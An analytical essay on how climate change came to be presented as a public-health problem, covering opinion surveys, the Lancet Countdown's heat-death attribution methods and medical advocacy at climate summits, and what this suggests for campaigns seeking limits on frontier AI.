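# Presenting climate change as a present public-health problem, and what it suggests for campaigns to limit advanced AI

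## What it means to present climate change as a health problem

Climate change damages people's health in several ways. Heat waves kill people, mostly the old and the sick. Floods, storms and fires injure people, dirtier air makes asthma and heart disease worse, and some infections spread into places that used to be free of them. For a long time the public heard little about these effects, and climate change was presented as a problem for ice, forests and polar bears.

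Around 2008, some doctors, medical journals and communication researchers began trying to change that. In *Reframing climate change as a public health issue*, Maibach, Nisbet and colleagues (2010) list early signs such as a World Health Day on protecting health from climate change, special issues of medical journals, and editorials urging health professionals to speak up. Experiments between 2009 and 2012 tested the idea on American readers, and the Lancet Countdown later began to count the health damage each year. More recently, Martinez-Diaz, Gordon and McBride (2025) argue in *Climate Clarity* that a lasting American coalition on climate will have to tie the issue to health and affordability.

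People campaigning for limits on advanced AI have reason to study how presenting climate change as a health problem went. They most fear a catastrophe that has not happened, and they have to decide how much to talk about the harm AI is already doing.

### The same facts, told twice

To frame an issue, in the standard definition from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), is to select some parts of reality and make them stand out in a text, so as to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. Entman's example was American foreign news during the cold war. Reporters picked out civil wars as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as atheist aggressors and offered US support for the other side as the remedy. A frame need not contain anything false, but Entman stresses that what the writer leaves out can matter as much as what the writer puts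 in.

Climate change can be presented as an environmental problem or a health problem. Burning coal, oil and gas warms the planet, which melts sea ice and makes heat waves longer and hotter. An environmental group will probably emphasize the ice. It will describe harm to animals and landscapes that will be worst decades from now, and call for emissions cuts to protect nature. A doctor will emphasize the heat waves, which already harm people such as children with asthma and old people in top-floor flats. The doctor's remedies will include cleaner power, walkable streets and heat warnings.

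The change of messenger may matter as much as the change of victim. According to the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2025), 60% of American adults in December 2024 trusted their own doctor as a source on the health harms of global warming, against 50% for climate scientists and 40% for environmental organisations. (The question was about health, so doctors had a home advantage.)

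Maibach and colleagues also wanted a new frame because opponents of climate policy had a good answer to the environmental one. They could say that if the economy grows, richer people can pay for adaptation later. That answer is harder to defend when climate change is already making people ill.

### Where the public started

In a 2003 national survey reported in *American Risk Perceptions* (Leiserowitz, 2005), Americans rated climate change a moderate risk that would mainly affect people and places far away and in the future. Maibach and colleagues later pointed out that no respondent mentioned a threat to people when asked for free associations with the subject.

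Five years later, the results were a little more mixed. *Public Perceptions of Climate Change as a Human Health Risk* (Akerlof, DeBono and colleagues, 2010) drew on a survey of 2,164 American adults from October and November 2008. Respondents were asked how many people worldwide die each year because of global warming, and could choose none, hundreds, thousands, millions or "don't know". Some 48% chose "don't know", as did 46% when asked about injuries and illness. When asked about deaths and about injuries and illness fifty years ahead, 50% chose "don't know" in each case. Among those who guessed the current number of deaths, "none" was the most common answer. The World Health Organization's estimate at the time was 150,000 deaths a year.

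Only about a third of those Americans thought global warming was already harming people in the United States. More expected serious or moderate harm to future generations (61%) than to themselves (32%).

Many people accepted that climate change was bad for their health when interviewers suggested it, but they had little idea how it harmed them. In a Canadian survey that Akerlof and colleagues analysed alongside the American one, 22% of respondents named breathing problems, unprompted, as a health risk of climate change, and almost 80% agreed once they saw them on a list. But it is easy to agree with an item on a list, and 79% in the same survey also accepted that climate change causes sunburn, probably because they were confusing it with the hole in the ozone layer.

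That gap between prompted and unprompted answers persists. The Yale and George Mason researchers found that between 2014 and 2024, the share of Americans who expected heat stroke to become more common where they live rose by 31 points, to 45%. The share who could name, unprompted, any health problem related to global warming rose by five points, to 37%. Although 39% thought warming was doing at least moderate harm to Americans' health, only 16% thought it was doing that much harm to their own.

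*Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, reports that by April 2026, 47% of respondents said global warming was harming people in the United States "right now". That is a real change since 2008, but the trend doesn't show whether health messages caused it. One of the researchers behind the ten-year comparison told the American Public Health Association that the increases came mostly from Democrats. In a March 2026 Pew poll, covered in Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), only a fifth of Republicans and right-leaning respondents thought climate change was harming people.

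### Two claims that are easy to run together

A health frame presents climate change through the illness and death it causes or through the health gained by acting on it. Maibach and colleagues treated these as different claims in a one-page essay they wrote for interviews in 2009, with one heading on how health will suffer without action and another on how it will benefit from action. *Public Engagement with Climate Change and Health* (Uppalapati, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) also separates them in its review of 93 studies of public audiences.

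To accept that climate change harms health now, a listener has to believe both that the planet is warming and that the warming contributed to a particular heat wave or a bad season for ticks. Someone who thinks climate change is a hoax has no reason to believe either. Even a convinced listener may settle for protections such as cooling centres, flood walls and mosquito control, which save lives but don't reduce emissions.

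A health co-benefit is a health gain from a climate measure that does not depend on slower warming. When a coal plant closes, for example, people downwind soon breathe cleaner air, whatever happens to the global temperature. People who doubt climate science can still want that. The claim that coal harms health also starts with more public agreement. In the December 2024 survey, 65% of Americans called coal at least moderately harmful to health, compared with 39% who thought the same of global warming's present effect on Americans.

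However, a person who accepts the co-benefit claim may have come to care only about clean air. That person would then have no reason to support the climate measure if there were a cheaper way to clean the air.

### Four things a message might change

Whether a health frame "works" depends on what one wants from it, and people who argue about this often have different outcomes in mind.

Concern is how worried people say they are about a problem. Policy support is whether they say they favour a given measure. Salience is how high they rank the problem among the issues they care about. Entman uses the word differently, to mean how noticeable a piece of information is in a text. Mobilisation is what people do about the problem, such as signing a petition, contacting a representative or voting on the issue.

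Levels of concern, salience, policy support and action on climate change can differ widely. In April 2026, 66% of American adults were at least somewhat worried about global warming, but only 14% called it extremely important to them personally, which is a rough measure of salience, though not a ranking against other issues. Yale's *Climate Change in the American Mind* survey from autumn 2025 found that 66% of registered voters wanted the country to use more renewable energy, but 2% were taking part in a campaign to get elected officials to act. One sample was of adults and the other of voters, but that doesn't explain so large a drop from concern to action. A message could raise concern by several points without changing the number of people who ever phone a legislator.

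Akerlof and colleagues also describe two bodies of research that disagree about which kind of harm moves people. Health communication researchers hold that a sense of personal risk is the strongest motive for changing behaviour, which would favour talking about your own child's asthma. Political scientists have found that a perceived threat to the nation is enough to produce support for a policy, and that self-interest matters less than people assume. Both could be right, since the first view is mostly about private behaviour and the second about support for government action.

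### Whom a message reaches

A message may get a positive response on average even if it pleases only people who already agree and irritates everyone else. Researchers on climate opinion therefore often divide US adults into the Six Americas, six groups sorted by their views on climate change and first identified in a national survey in the autumn of 2008. The descriptions below follow *Global Warming's Six Americas*, from the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication. The 2008 figures for each group's share of US adults come from Maibach and colleagues, and the later ones come from the same centre's *Global Warming's Six Americas, Fall 2023*.

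| Group | Typical view | 2008 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | Convinced that warming is human-caused and urgent; strongly support climate policy | 18% | 28% |
| Concerned | Think it is a serious threat, but a distant one and a lower priority | 33% | 29% |
| Cautious | Have not made up their minds | 19% | 15% |
| Disengaged | Know little about it and rarely hear of it | 12% | 6% |
| Doubtful | Think it is not happening or is natural; see little risk | 11% | 11% |
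| Dismissive | Reject it; most endorse conspiracy theories about it | 7% | 11% |

Maibach and colleagues expected a health frame to be most useful with the four groups in the middle, who were unsure how well they understood the issue and still fairly open to seeing it differently. Those groups fell from 75% of adults in 2008 to 61% in 2023, mainly because the Alarmed group grew.

The Doubtful and the Dismissive are a harder test of the health frame. Uppalapati and colleagues cite survey research showing that between 2014 and 2020 every group from the Alarmed to the Disengaged learned a good deal about climate and health, while the Doubtful and the Dismissive learned little or nothing. If a health frame is meant to reach people who are unmoved by the environmental one, it matters a great deal whether those people are the Cautious or the Dismissive.

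### Why campaigners on AI are interested

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some campaigners want to prevent it with frontier limits, meaning binding rules on the most capable AI models: required testing, approval before release, or caps on development. Their difficulty resembles the one climate campaigners had in 2003. The danger is remote from anything most people have lived through and very hard to picture, even though it may be only years away, as many AI campaigners think.

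The present harms of AI, both those it is already causing and those many people feel it is causing, are easy to picture. They include harm to children from chatbots, job loss, bias, and the effects of data centres on nearby towns. The obvious suggestion is for campaigners to lead with these harms, as the doctors led with asthma, and let the larger worry follow.

The obvious fear is dilution, meaning that stressing present harms reduces concern about catastrophe or support for limits meant to prevent it. Dilution can happen in three ways, and evidence against one does little to rule out the others.

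People may worry less about catastrophe because their attention has gone to another risk, an effect called displacement. An experiment can detect this fairly easily by showing some people a message about present harms and then asking everyone how much they worry about extinction.

Alternatively, people may stay worried but support measures that don't limit frontier AI. A voter alarmed about what chatbots do to children may back an age limit, get it, and feel that the government has dealt with AI. The age limit may be a good law, but it would do nothing to limit frontier AI. You would have to look at the bills to notice this problem, because a survey of concern wouldn't show it.

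The remaining possibility is that the campaigners themselves stop talking about catastrophe. A group that wins members and meetings by talking about jobs has a strong incentive to keep doing so, and after a few years it may have dropped the subject of catastrophe altogether. That change wouldn't show up in experiments on the public either, but it would show up in what the group publishes and what it asks politicians for.

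How much any of this matters depends on whether present and future harm come from the same source, so that one limit reduces both. This might be called the shared-cause condition. A coal plant is the clearest climate example. It emits soot, which damages the lungs of people nearby this year, and carbon dioxide, which warms the planet for centuries. Closing the plant to protect the neighbours' lungs also stops its carbon dioxide emissions, whether or not the neighbours ever thought about the climate.

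But closing the plant is only one way to reduce its soot. The New Republic's *Life in a Warming World* mentions coal-burning power plants among the facilities subject to American limits on fine particles, and an operator can meet such a limit by fitting a filter that catches soot but lets carbon dioxide through. Even when two harms share a source, the limit people end up supporting will reduce both only if it acts on the source itself or on something both harms depend on.

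For AI, it is much less clear that such a limit exists, or that the public would choose it. A rule that makes data centres pay for their own electricity addresses a present complaint but does not limit what the models can do. A halt to building the largest data centres might ease the complaint and also slow the growth of the models' abilities. Mandatory testing before release could cover both a chatbot's behaviour with children and its ability to help someone build a weapon, if legislators wrote the rule that way. The later cases test the condition, first in American law on greenhouse gases and then in the politics of AI.

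## The Lancet Countdown: counting the health damage each year

In the 2008 American survey that Akerlof and colleagues analysed, nearly half the respondents said they did not know how many people global warming kills each year. The Lancet Countdown, a large group of researchers who publish in the medical journal *The Lancet* and its sister titles, tries to supply such numbers every year. Its tenth report came out on 28 October 2026. According to the group's *1.1.5 Heat-related mortality* (2026), heat killed an estimated 710,000 people worldwide in 2023, the highest total in a series that starts in 2006, and human-caused climate change accounted for 71.5% of those deaths. In the group's *2026 Report* (2026), its experts call for formal recognition of climate change as a global health emergency.

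### Who counts, and what they count

University College London leads the Countdown with funding from the Wellcome Trust, a health research charity, according to the Potsdam Institute's *Annual heat-related deaths surge to 546 000 in the last decade* (2025). The World Health Organization (WHO) collaborates on the global report, which in 2026 had 146 contributors from 71 institutions. A separate European team publishes its own report, with funding from Wellcome and the European Union. The Countdown is open about wanting to influence policy. Its stated aim, in *Tracking Progress on Health and Climate Change*, is to put health at the centre of how decision makers respond to climate change.

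The Lancet Countdown's *Data Explorer* (2026) sorts its 54 indicators into five groups. One covers hazards and their effects, such as heat deaths, drought and working hours lost to heat (573 billion in 2025). Another covers adaptation, and includes the finding that 56 of 194 WHO member states have a national health and climate strategy, up from 14 a decade ago. A third, on mitigation and co-benefits, covers energy, transport, food and the pollution they cause. The fourth is about money, and the last is about how much attention the subject gets from the public, politicians and others.

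Some of the indicators have improved. Across 65 countries, deaths from the smoke of household fires and stoves fell from 2.4 million in 2016 to 2.0 million in 2023, and investment in clean energy reached a record $2.1 trillion in 2025.

### A date in the calendar

Climate change is too slow to be news on any particular day, but an annual report gives journalists a date and a new figure, often a record. The timing also helps. The WHO issued *Climate change is a growing health emergency, Lancet Countdown warns* (2026) on the day the report was published, in the run-up to the COP31 climate summit.

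*The 2025 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (Romanello, Walawender and colleagues, 2025) found 12 of its 20 indicators of health threats at record levels. It estimated that heat killed an average of 546,000 people a year in the latest decade with data, and that air pollution from fossil fuels killed 2.5 million a year. Ollie Jay, a co-chair of the group that produced the heat estimates, told reporters that the heat figure came to about one death every minute, according to Health Policy Watch's *Climate change is here and it's killing millions*. The environmental magazine Grist used the same line and pointed out that the Countdown's language had become more dire over the years. The 2020 report warned that climate change threatened to undo fifty years of gains in public health, and by 2025 the Countdown was describing damage already under way.

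The Countdown's figure of 710,000 is not comparable with the previous year's 546,000. The older figure is a ten-year average and the newer one is for a single very hot year, so the 30% difference does not show a rise over twelve months. The Countdown also switched to a new model in 2026, so even two averages would not be comparable across the editions.

### From a hot day to a number of deaths

Doctors seldom write "heat" on a death certificate. When an old man with a weak heart dies on a hot afternoon, the doctor usually records heart failure as the cause. Researchers therefore have to estimate heat deaths from statistics.

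Researchers start with daily temperatures and death counts for a place over many years, and fit a curve relating the two. Deaths are usually lowest at some mild temperature and rise as days get hotter or colder. The relative risk (RR) of a hot day is the death rate at that temperature divided by the death rate at the mild one. The models also include a delay, because some people die a few days after the heat.

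Suppose a hot day has a relative risk of 1.10, and 1,000 people die. It is tempting to say that heat killed 100 of them, but the 1,000 already includes the extra deaths. Without the heat there would have been about 909, since 909 × 1.10 is 1,000. The share of deaths due to heat, which epidemiologists call the attributable fraction, is

(RR − 1) / RR = 0.10 / 1.10 ≈ 0.091

so heat accounts for about 91 deaths. Adding up the results for every hot day and every place gives the yearly total.

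Many countries don't have good daily death records. For those, the Countdown's researchers predict the curve from places that do, using a database that covers 129 countries. They combine the curve with yearly death estimates from the Global Burden of Disease project. The 710,000 figure is a model estimate, and nobody could identify the individual deaths it includes.

### How many would have died anyway

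Heat killed people long before anyone burned coal on a large scale, so researchers have to separate the deaths due to warming from those that would have happened anyway. They estimate what each day's temperature would have been without human influence on the climate, use the same curve to estimate deaths at those cooler temperatures, and subtract that number from the estimate for the actual temperatures.

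If the same day had been a little cooler without human-caused warming, with a relative risk of 1.04 (a number invented for this example), about 945 people would have died, 36 of them because of heat. Subtracting those 36 from the original 91 leaves 55 deaths due to warming, or 60% of the day's heat deaths. On the Countdown's figures for 2023, the same subtraction gives roughly 508,000 deaths due to warming and 202,000 that would have happened without it.

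One or two degrees of warming can account for most heat deaths because they push mild days into the range where deaths begin to rise and make already dangerous days much worse. In *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe*, Barnes, Masselot and colleagues (2026) estimated that heat caused 430,365 deaths in 854 cities during the summers from 2000 to 2025, of which 233,626 were due to human-caused warming. Warming's share of heat deaths rose from 39% in 2000 to 68% in 2025 (uncertainty range 56% to 77%), while the number that would have occurred without this warming stayed fairly flat.

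Heat killed more people in these cities in the summer of 2003 than in the summer of 2025, according to the main estimate. But warming accounted for only 42% of the deaths in 2003.

Heat deaths also rise when a town has more old people, even if its weather doesn't change. Kriit, Chen-Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Europe report of the Lancet Countdown*, measured heatwave exposure among infants and people over 64 in person-days, with one person-day meaning one person living through one heatwave day. Yearly exposure rose 254% between the 1990s and 2015–24. Heatwave days became 129% more frequent, and the rest of the rise came from growth in the number of people in those age groups.

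Barnes and colleagues avoided this problem by holding population and death rates fixed, so that only the temperature differed between their two scenarios. When they let population and death rates change over the years, the death toll for 2025 rose to about the level of 2003, but the share due to warming hardly changed. The share is therefore a much more reliable measure of the effect of warming than the trend in total deaths.

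This subtraction would probably be the hardest part of a similar yearly count of AI's present harms. Climate scientists can estimate with reasonable confidence what temperatures would have been without warming, but economists have no method nearly as good for estimating what a year's labour market would have been without AI.

### How the distinction gets lost

Kriit and colleagues estimate that Europe had 62,775 heat-related deaths in 2024, but they don't say how many were due to warming. Particle.news headlined its story on the *Lancet Countdown* "Climate Change Drove 62,000 Heat Deaths in Europe in 2024".

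That is an exaggeration, though not a wild one. Barnes and colleagues put warming's share at 64% in 2023 and 68% in 2025. If 2024 was similar, and their cities are representative of the continent, warming caused around 40,000 of the deaths. The true claim would have been alarming enough, and the exaggerated one is easy for an opponent to correct. Listeners who hear the correction may discount the whole number.

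Professional institutions also blur the distinction between all heat deaths and those caused by climate change. The Potsdam Institute, whose scientists contributed to the 2025 report, announced in its headline that yearly heat deaths had surged to 546,000 "due to climate change". Most people will read that as attributing all 546,000 deaths to climate change, though it could refer only to the increase.

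The 2026 edition is better on this point because it gives the total and the share due to warming in the same sentence. The UN News story carried by Global Issues, *Record heat-related deaths in 2023, WHO-partnered report finds* (2026), also gave both at the top.

### Deaths from soot

Fine particles in smoke and exhaust cause the 2.5 million deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution by damaging the heart and lungs. These deaths would happen even if carbon dioxide had no effect on the climate.

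The Countdown's researchers count them to show what a country would gain by giving up fossil fuels, and cleaner air is a large part of that gain. This is a sensible thing to measure. In the Europe report, Kriit and colleagues list it as a co-benefit and track carbon dioxide alongside it.

The death figures become misleading when people combine deaths from different causes. *Climate change inaction costs millions of lives each year, report warns*, a release from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, attributes the millions to heat, air pollution, disease and food insecurity in one list. The text is defensible because it mentions dependence on fossil fuels, but the headline mentions only "climate change inaction". The Health Policy Watch headline also dropped "inaction" and said climate change itself was killing millions. A caption in newmobility.news' *Lancet Countdown warns* (2025)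 attributed the 2.5 million deaths to a combination of air pollution, heat, drought and wildfires. The 2025 report's heat and pollution deaths add up to about 3 million a year, but pollution accounts for more than four fifths of them, and heat alone for fewer than a million.

The label matters because soot and carbon dioxide don't always fall together, as Kriit and colleagues' figures for the European Union show.

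| Source, EU, 2000 to 2022 | Deaths from fine particles | Carbon dioxide emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants | down 84% | down 34% |
| Transport | down 58% | no clear change |
| Homes | up 4% | down 30% |

Europe's air became much cleaner even though people kept driving. In transport, Kriit and colleagues credit this to end-of-pipe controls, meaning equipment that cleans exhaust after the fuel has burned. In the European countries outside the EU, deaths from transport pollution fell by 52% while carbon dioxide from transport rose by 23%.

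In homes, however, health effects got slightly worse because more households now burn wood and other solid biomass. These fuels are very smoky, but they officially count as renewable energy, so the switch to them counts as climate progress.

These numbers are a problem for arguments that rely on the shared-cause condition. Power plants and cars do cause both harms, yet governments removed most of the present harm from power plants and more than half from cars, while reducing the future harm far less. The health argument also gets weaker as governments succeed. On the figures above, a tonne of carbon dioxide from an EU power plant now comes with about a quarter of the soot deaths it came with in 2000, so someone who wanted the plant closed to protect the neighbours' lungs has much less reason to want that now.

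The co-benefit argument is still useful. Coal's share of EU electricity fell from 21.7% in 2016 to 11.8% in 2023, and a closed coal plant emits neither soot nor carbon dioxide. But the argument works best before plants have fitted filters. If AI companies can cheaply fix the most visible harms of their products without limiting what their most capable models can do, campaigners who base the case for frontier limits on those harms should expect their argument to weaken in the same way.

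### Objections to the count

Cold also kills people, and warming should reduce the number of very cold days. This is a serious objection to treating the heat total as the net effect of climate change on temperature-related deaths. *Beyond the 1.5°C planetary boundary* uses a baseline of 1.22 million deaths from heart and circulatory disease due to unsuitable temperatures in 2019. High temperatures caused only 0.21 million of these.

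Kriit and colleagues deal with cold in a single sentence, citing projections that heat deaths in Europe will rise steeply between 2050 and 2100, by more than cold deaths fall. *State‐of‐Art in Studying the Public Health Effects of Heat*, a research review, reaches the same conclusion about the second half of the century. This is a good answer, at least as far as temperature goes, to the claim that warming will save lives overall in the long run, but it doesn't cover deaths to date. The Countdown's heat total is a gross figure, so it doesn't show whether warming has so far raised or lowered combined deaths from heat and cold. A better defence of the total is that heat deaths are worth counting on their own, because milder winters in Oslo don't protect pensioners in Seville from heat, and preventing heat deaths takes its own measures.

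Another objection is that people adapt. They buy air conditioners, cities open cooling centres, and hospitals learn what to expect. The Countdown's researchers assume that a given temperature is equally deadly throughout the period, and they concede that this could make their estimate of heat deaths too high. Barnes and colleagues make the same assumption, using curves that relate temperature to deaths in data from 2000 to 2019. They are less sure which way the error goes, because populations are also getting older and have more chronic disease, which would make the same heat more deadly. They argue that holding the curves fixed at least isolates the effect of temperature. That seems right for the share of deaths due to warming, though they say the bias could run in either direction even there.

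The estimates also depend on what researchers count as a heat death. An earlier study of the 2003 heatwave attributed about 70% of the heat deaths in central Paris and about 20% in London to climate change. Barnes and colleagues get 30% for Paris and 36% for London. They explain that the earlier researchers counted only days above a fixed threshold and asked how much more likely warming had made such a death toll, rather than how many fewer people would have died in a cooler summer. Both answers can be correct, but a newspaper that prints "climate change caused 70% of the deaths" is unlikely to explain which question the researchers asked.

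Official figures offer a rough check. For London in the summer of 2025, the UK Health Security Agency estimated 317 heat-related deaths, while Barnes and colleagues estimated 416. For Madrid, the official monitoring system reported 451, compared with their 544. Some gap is expected because the methods and age groups differ, but the estimates are at least of the same order of magnitude, and the uncertainty ranges for London overlap.

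The global total, however, depends heavily on places that lack the excellent records of London and Madrid. Robles Fontán, Krishna and colleagues (2026) write in *Data-driven estimation of the onset of heat-related mortality in five Indian cities* that researchers still have a poor idea of the temperature at which deaths begin to rise in Indian cities. They had to work with short, noisy records, which covered only five years in Delhi and Mumbai. An error in India's curve would change the global total by a lot.

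Readers can also reasonably be wary of a count made by people who are calling for a declaration of emergency. The Countdown's researchers publish their data, their code and a list of caveats for the heat indicator, which is more than most campaigns do. They also publish results that don't help their cause. Kriit and colleagues found no clear trend in European deaths from wildfire smoke between 2003 and 2024, and no general increase in the climate's suitability for the ticks that carry Lyme disease. Exaggeration tends to come later, as the report is turned into headlines.

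### Who is paying attention

The Countdown also tracks whether people connect climate change with health. In 2025, according to Inside Climate News' *'Millions of Avoidable Deaths'*, public awareness of climate threats was growing worldwide while governments and companies retreated. In the gloomier 2026 Europe report, Kriit and colleagues describe a worrying decline in engagement. Most of their indicators do show that attention to the link is low or falling, but some of the evidence is weaker than their description suggests.

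To gauge public opinion, Kriit and colleagues used Eurobarometer surveys, which ask people to name the most important issues facing their country. Health has been in the top three since 2016. Climate change rose from twelfth place in 2005 to fifth or sixth between 2019 and 2024, and then stopped rising. The share of people who named both peaked at 3.6% in 2021, during the pandemic, and was 1.2% in 2023 and 2024. Kriit and colleagues infer that Europeans mostly think of the two as separate issues. That may be true, but the survey can't show it, because it measures which issues people consider most important, not whether they see a link between them. Someone can be sure that heatwaves kill people and still name prices and war.

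In the European Parliament, 21 speeches linked climate and health in 2024, down from 66 in 2023 and 91 in 2021. Kriit and colleagues acknowledge that 2024 was an election year, and speeches about climate change of any kind fell from 714 in 2023 to 204 in 2024. The share of climate speeches that made the link to health rose slightly, from about 9% to about 10%. The fall from about 15% in 2021 is harder to explain, though the pandemic had made health a prominent topic that year.

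Party press releases give a longer and better record. Kriit and colleagues analysed about 550,000 of them, from 139 parties in 24 countries. The share linking climate and health rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, especially among social democrats, but by 2024 had fallen back to its pre-pandemic level of around 1%. Radical right parties made the link least often. Europe's heads of state and government made it in only 36 of some 70,000 posts on X over three years.

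The media figures cover only TikTok. Of about 20,000 climate videos that news outlets posted there in 2024, 13.5% had a health term in the description. In their summary, Kriit and colleagues list the media among the areas of decline, but one year of data from one platform can't show a decline.

The Countdown has published every year since 2017, but its own researchers find that the parties discuss climate and health about as much as they did before the pandemic. The yearly reports may still have had an effect, since nobody knows what European politicians would have talked about without them. Experiments are a better way to find out whether such figures change people's minds.

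The evidence from the courts is more encouraging. Kriit and colleagues examined 961 documents from European climate cases between 2011 and 2024, and 561 of them mentioned health. References to health peaked in 2020 and 2021 and have fallen since, but remain above their level before 2019. The evidence from companies is harder to interpret. In 2024, 78% of the European banks that reported to the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for responsible business, mentioned health and climate change close together at least once, compared with fewer than half of health-care companies.

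## Doctors and medical journals as climate campaigners

The Lancet Countdown mainly supplies numbers, while other parts of the medical profession have spent nearly two decades telling governments what to do about climate change. Their demands have grown from better disease surveillance to an end to fossil fuels, but governments have mostly acted on the early, modest ones.

### From a theme day to a joint editorial

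On 7 April 2008 the WHO made climate change the theme of World Health Day, its yearly awareness campaign. Ban Ki-moon, then the UN Secretary-General, complained that people sometimes debated climate change "as if it affected only the planet". Chan (2008), the WHO's director-general, made the medical case in *The impact of climate change on human health*, listing malnutrition after failed harvests, injuries from storms and floods, diarrhoea from dirty or scarce water, deaths in heatwaves, and the spread of insects that carry malaria and dengue.

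Chan wanted policymakers to act urgently and hoped that worried citizens would push them. But the measures she named, such as better forecasting of disease and stronger basic health services, were all ways of coping with climate change, and she didn't ask any country to cut its emissions.

National medical associations later took stronger positions. The Australian Medical Association declared climate change a health emergency in 2019. The American Medical Association called it a public health crisis in 2022 and backed halving US emissions by 2030.

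The campaign's most ambitious document was an editorial that more than 200 health journals published in September 2021, ahead of the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow. Its 19 authors included the editors of *The Lancet*, *The BMJ*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *East African Medical Journal*. In *Call for Emergency Action to Limit Global Temperature Increases*, Atwoli, Baqui and colleagues (2021) asked governments to keep warming below 1.5°C and to redesign transport, cities, food production and financial markets. They wanted rich countries to reach net-zero emissions before 2050 and to give poorer ones more than the $100 billion a year already promised, as grants rather than loans. They also wanted large debts forgiven. They urged fellow health professionals to hold leaders to account and health institutions to sell their fossil fuel investments.

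Atwoli and colleagues warned of both present harm and future catastrophe. They began with damage already under way, including a rise of more than 50% in heat deaths among people over 65 in twenty years. They then warned that warming beyond 1.5°C could push natural systems past tipping points and leave the world in a dangerously unstable state. Emissions drive both harms, so both supported their demand to cut emissions fast.

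### Health at the climate summits

COP28, held in Dubai in 2023, was the first UN climate summit with a Health Day. By February 2024, 147 governments and the European Union had endorsed its health declaration. They promised early warning systems for disease, a health workforce ready for climate shocks, more research and more investment. They also noted that deep cuts in emissions would be good for health, but they promised to curb emissions only from the health care sector.

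The words "fossil fuels" do not appear in the declaration. Kuwait, Qatar, Iraq and the host, the United Arab Emirates, all endorsed it, which suggests that oil exporters saw little threat in it. Saudi Arabia, Russia and India were not on the list. The summit's formal talks produced an agreement to move away from fossil fuels, but the health declaration was a separate, voluntary document.

Two years later Brazil's health ministry, working with the WHO, launched the Belém Health Action Plan at COP30. *Brazil Wins Limited Backing for COP30 Climate-Health Plan* (Anderson, 2025) describes the plan's 60 voluntary actions, which include disease monitoring linked to weather forecasts, protection for people who work in the heat, and clinics that can withstand floods. About two dozen countries endorsed the plan at the launch. Endorsing countries must report on their progress by 2028, but they face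 no penalty if they have made none.

The plan included clean energy and sustainable transport, but not the phasing out of fossil fuels. *COP30 Ends With No Text On Fossil Fuels Phase-Out* (Anderson, 2025), in *Health Policy Watch*, reports that, according to people familiar with the negotiations, the summit's Brazilian presidency explicitly ordered that omission. The main talks also ended without a text on phasing out fossil fuels.

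The language grew more urgent in 2026. In September, researchers writing in *The Lancet* asked the WHO to declare climate change a public health emergency of international concern, the same declaration it made for covid-19, according to Wits University's *Call for the WHO to declare the climate crisis a public health* (2026). On the opening day of COP31 in Antalya, Türkiye, the UN's climate chief described a health emergency of "pandemic scale", Euronews reported in *Climate crisis now a health emergency of ‘pandemic scale’, UN warns* (2026).

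The first draft of the summit's main decision had a whole paragraph on health, which began by acknowledging that climate change was already harming people. Advocates had wanted that for years. But Anderson (2026), in *Health Wins Key Mention In COP31 Draft Decision Document*, pointed out that the health passages contained no targets, no money and no new duties for governments. The draft also called for phasing out fossil fuels, but Anderson expected the oil states to remove that call.

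They succeeded within days. At noon on 22 November, when the talks had already overrun, a draft still recognised the link between climate and health, according to the Global Climate and Health Alliance, which represents more than 300 health organisations. In Walsh (2026), *COP31*, the alliance's policy lead described a "chasm" between that brief passage and real action. Hours later the hosts proposed a compromise, called the Antalya Pact, that did not mention health. The alliance's director, Jeni Miller, complained about the omission in Walsh (2026), *COP31 Climate Summit a Betrayal of Everyone’s Health*.

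The European Union, the United Kingdom and several island states rejected the pact because it lacked a clear reference to fossil fuels. Fletcher (2026), in *COP31 Climate Summit That Could Not Say ‘Fossil Fuels’*, reports that the talks ran 44 hours over and ended without a main decision for the first time since 2000. However, Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) records that around 80 countries signed a separate pledge to get 35% of their final energy from electricity by 2035, which would clean up city air if the electricity came from clean sources.

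Negotiators could easily put health into the first draft, or take it out again, because it committed nobody to anything. They fought over fossil fuels until the end.

### Plans, money and coal

The WHO found that 91% of national climate plans mentioned health in 2023, up from 70% in 2019. Far fewer countries have prepared in detail. Anderson reported at COP30 that only 28 countries had finished a national plan for adapting their health systems. A WHO-led alliance on climate and health had 101 members, but only France, Japan and the United Kingdom had completed all four assessments it asks for.

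The plans have received much less money than they require. The UN Environment Programme estimates that low- and middle-income countries need at least $11 billion a year for basic health adaptation. Anderson estimates that they receive $500 million to $700 million a year in climate finance specifically for health, or 2% of adaptation funding. Governments added no money when they launched the Belém plan. Health Policy Watch's *Global Philanthropies Commit $300 Million at COP30 Towards Climate And Health Solutions* reports that a group of more than 35 foundations gave $300 million. That would cover about ten days of the estimated need.

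A more encouraging analysis by the Rockefeller Foundation found that finance for climate and health rose from under $1 billion in 2018 to $7.1 billion in 2022. The foundation must be using a far wider definition, and much of the money was loans. Still, funding was rising, at least until the aid cuts of 2025, which reduced health aid overall by about a fifth.

The statements that governments attached to the COP28 declaration show roughly what they took from the health argument. Austria described climate advisers for hospitals and a revised heat plan. Belgium listed mosquito control and lower emissions from health care. Canada announced 55 million Canadian dollars over five years to help health authorities prepare. Barbados was unusual in mentioning cleaner power and transport as ways to reduce air pollution.

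Doctors have had more influence over fossil fuels in some local campaigns. In Ontario, the provincial medical association began campaigning against smog in the late 1990s and published estimates of how many people it killed. By the 2003 election all three main parties had promised to close the province's coal plants, and the last one stopped burning coal in 2014. Consultants for the government had found that closing the plants was cheaper than fitting strict pollution controls, once they counted the damage to health and the environment.

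Ontario's doctors had two advantages over the doctors in Antalya. They could point to cleaner air as an added benefit, and the government they were addressing owned the plants.

### Why it might matter that a doctor is speaking

The medical profession is confident of its influence largely because surveys show that people trust it. The Yale and George Mason survey found that Americans trust their own doctor more than climate scientists or environmental groups on the health effects of warming. In Gallup's December 2024 poll, 76% of Americans rated nurses' honesty and ethics as high or very high, against 53% for doctors. The rating for doctors had been 65% in 2019 and 77% in 2020, so trust in them can fall sharply within a few years.

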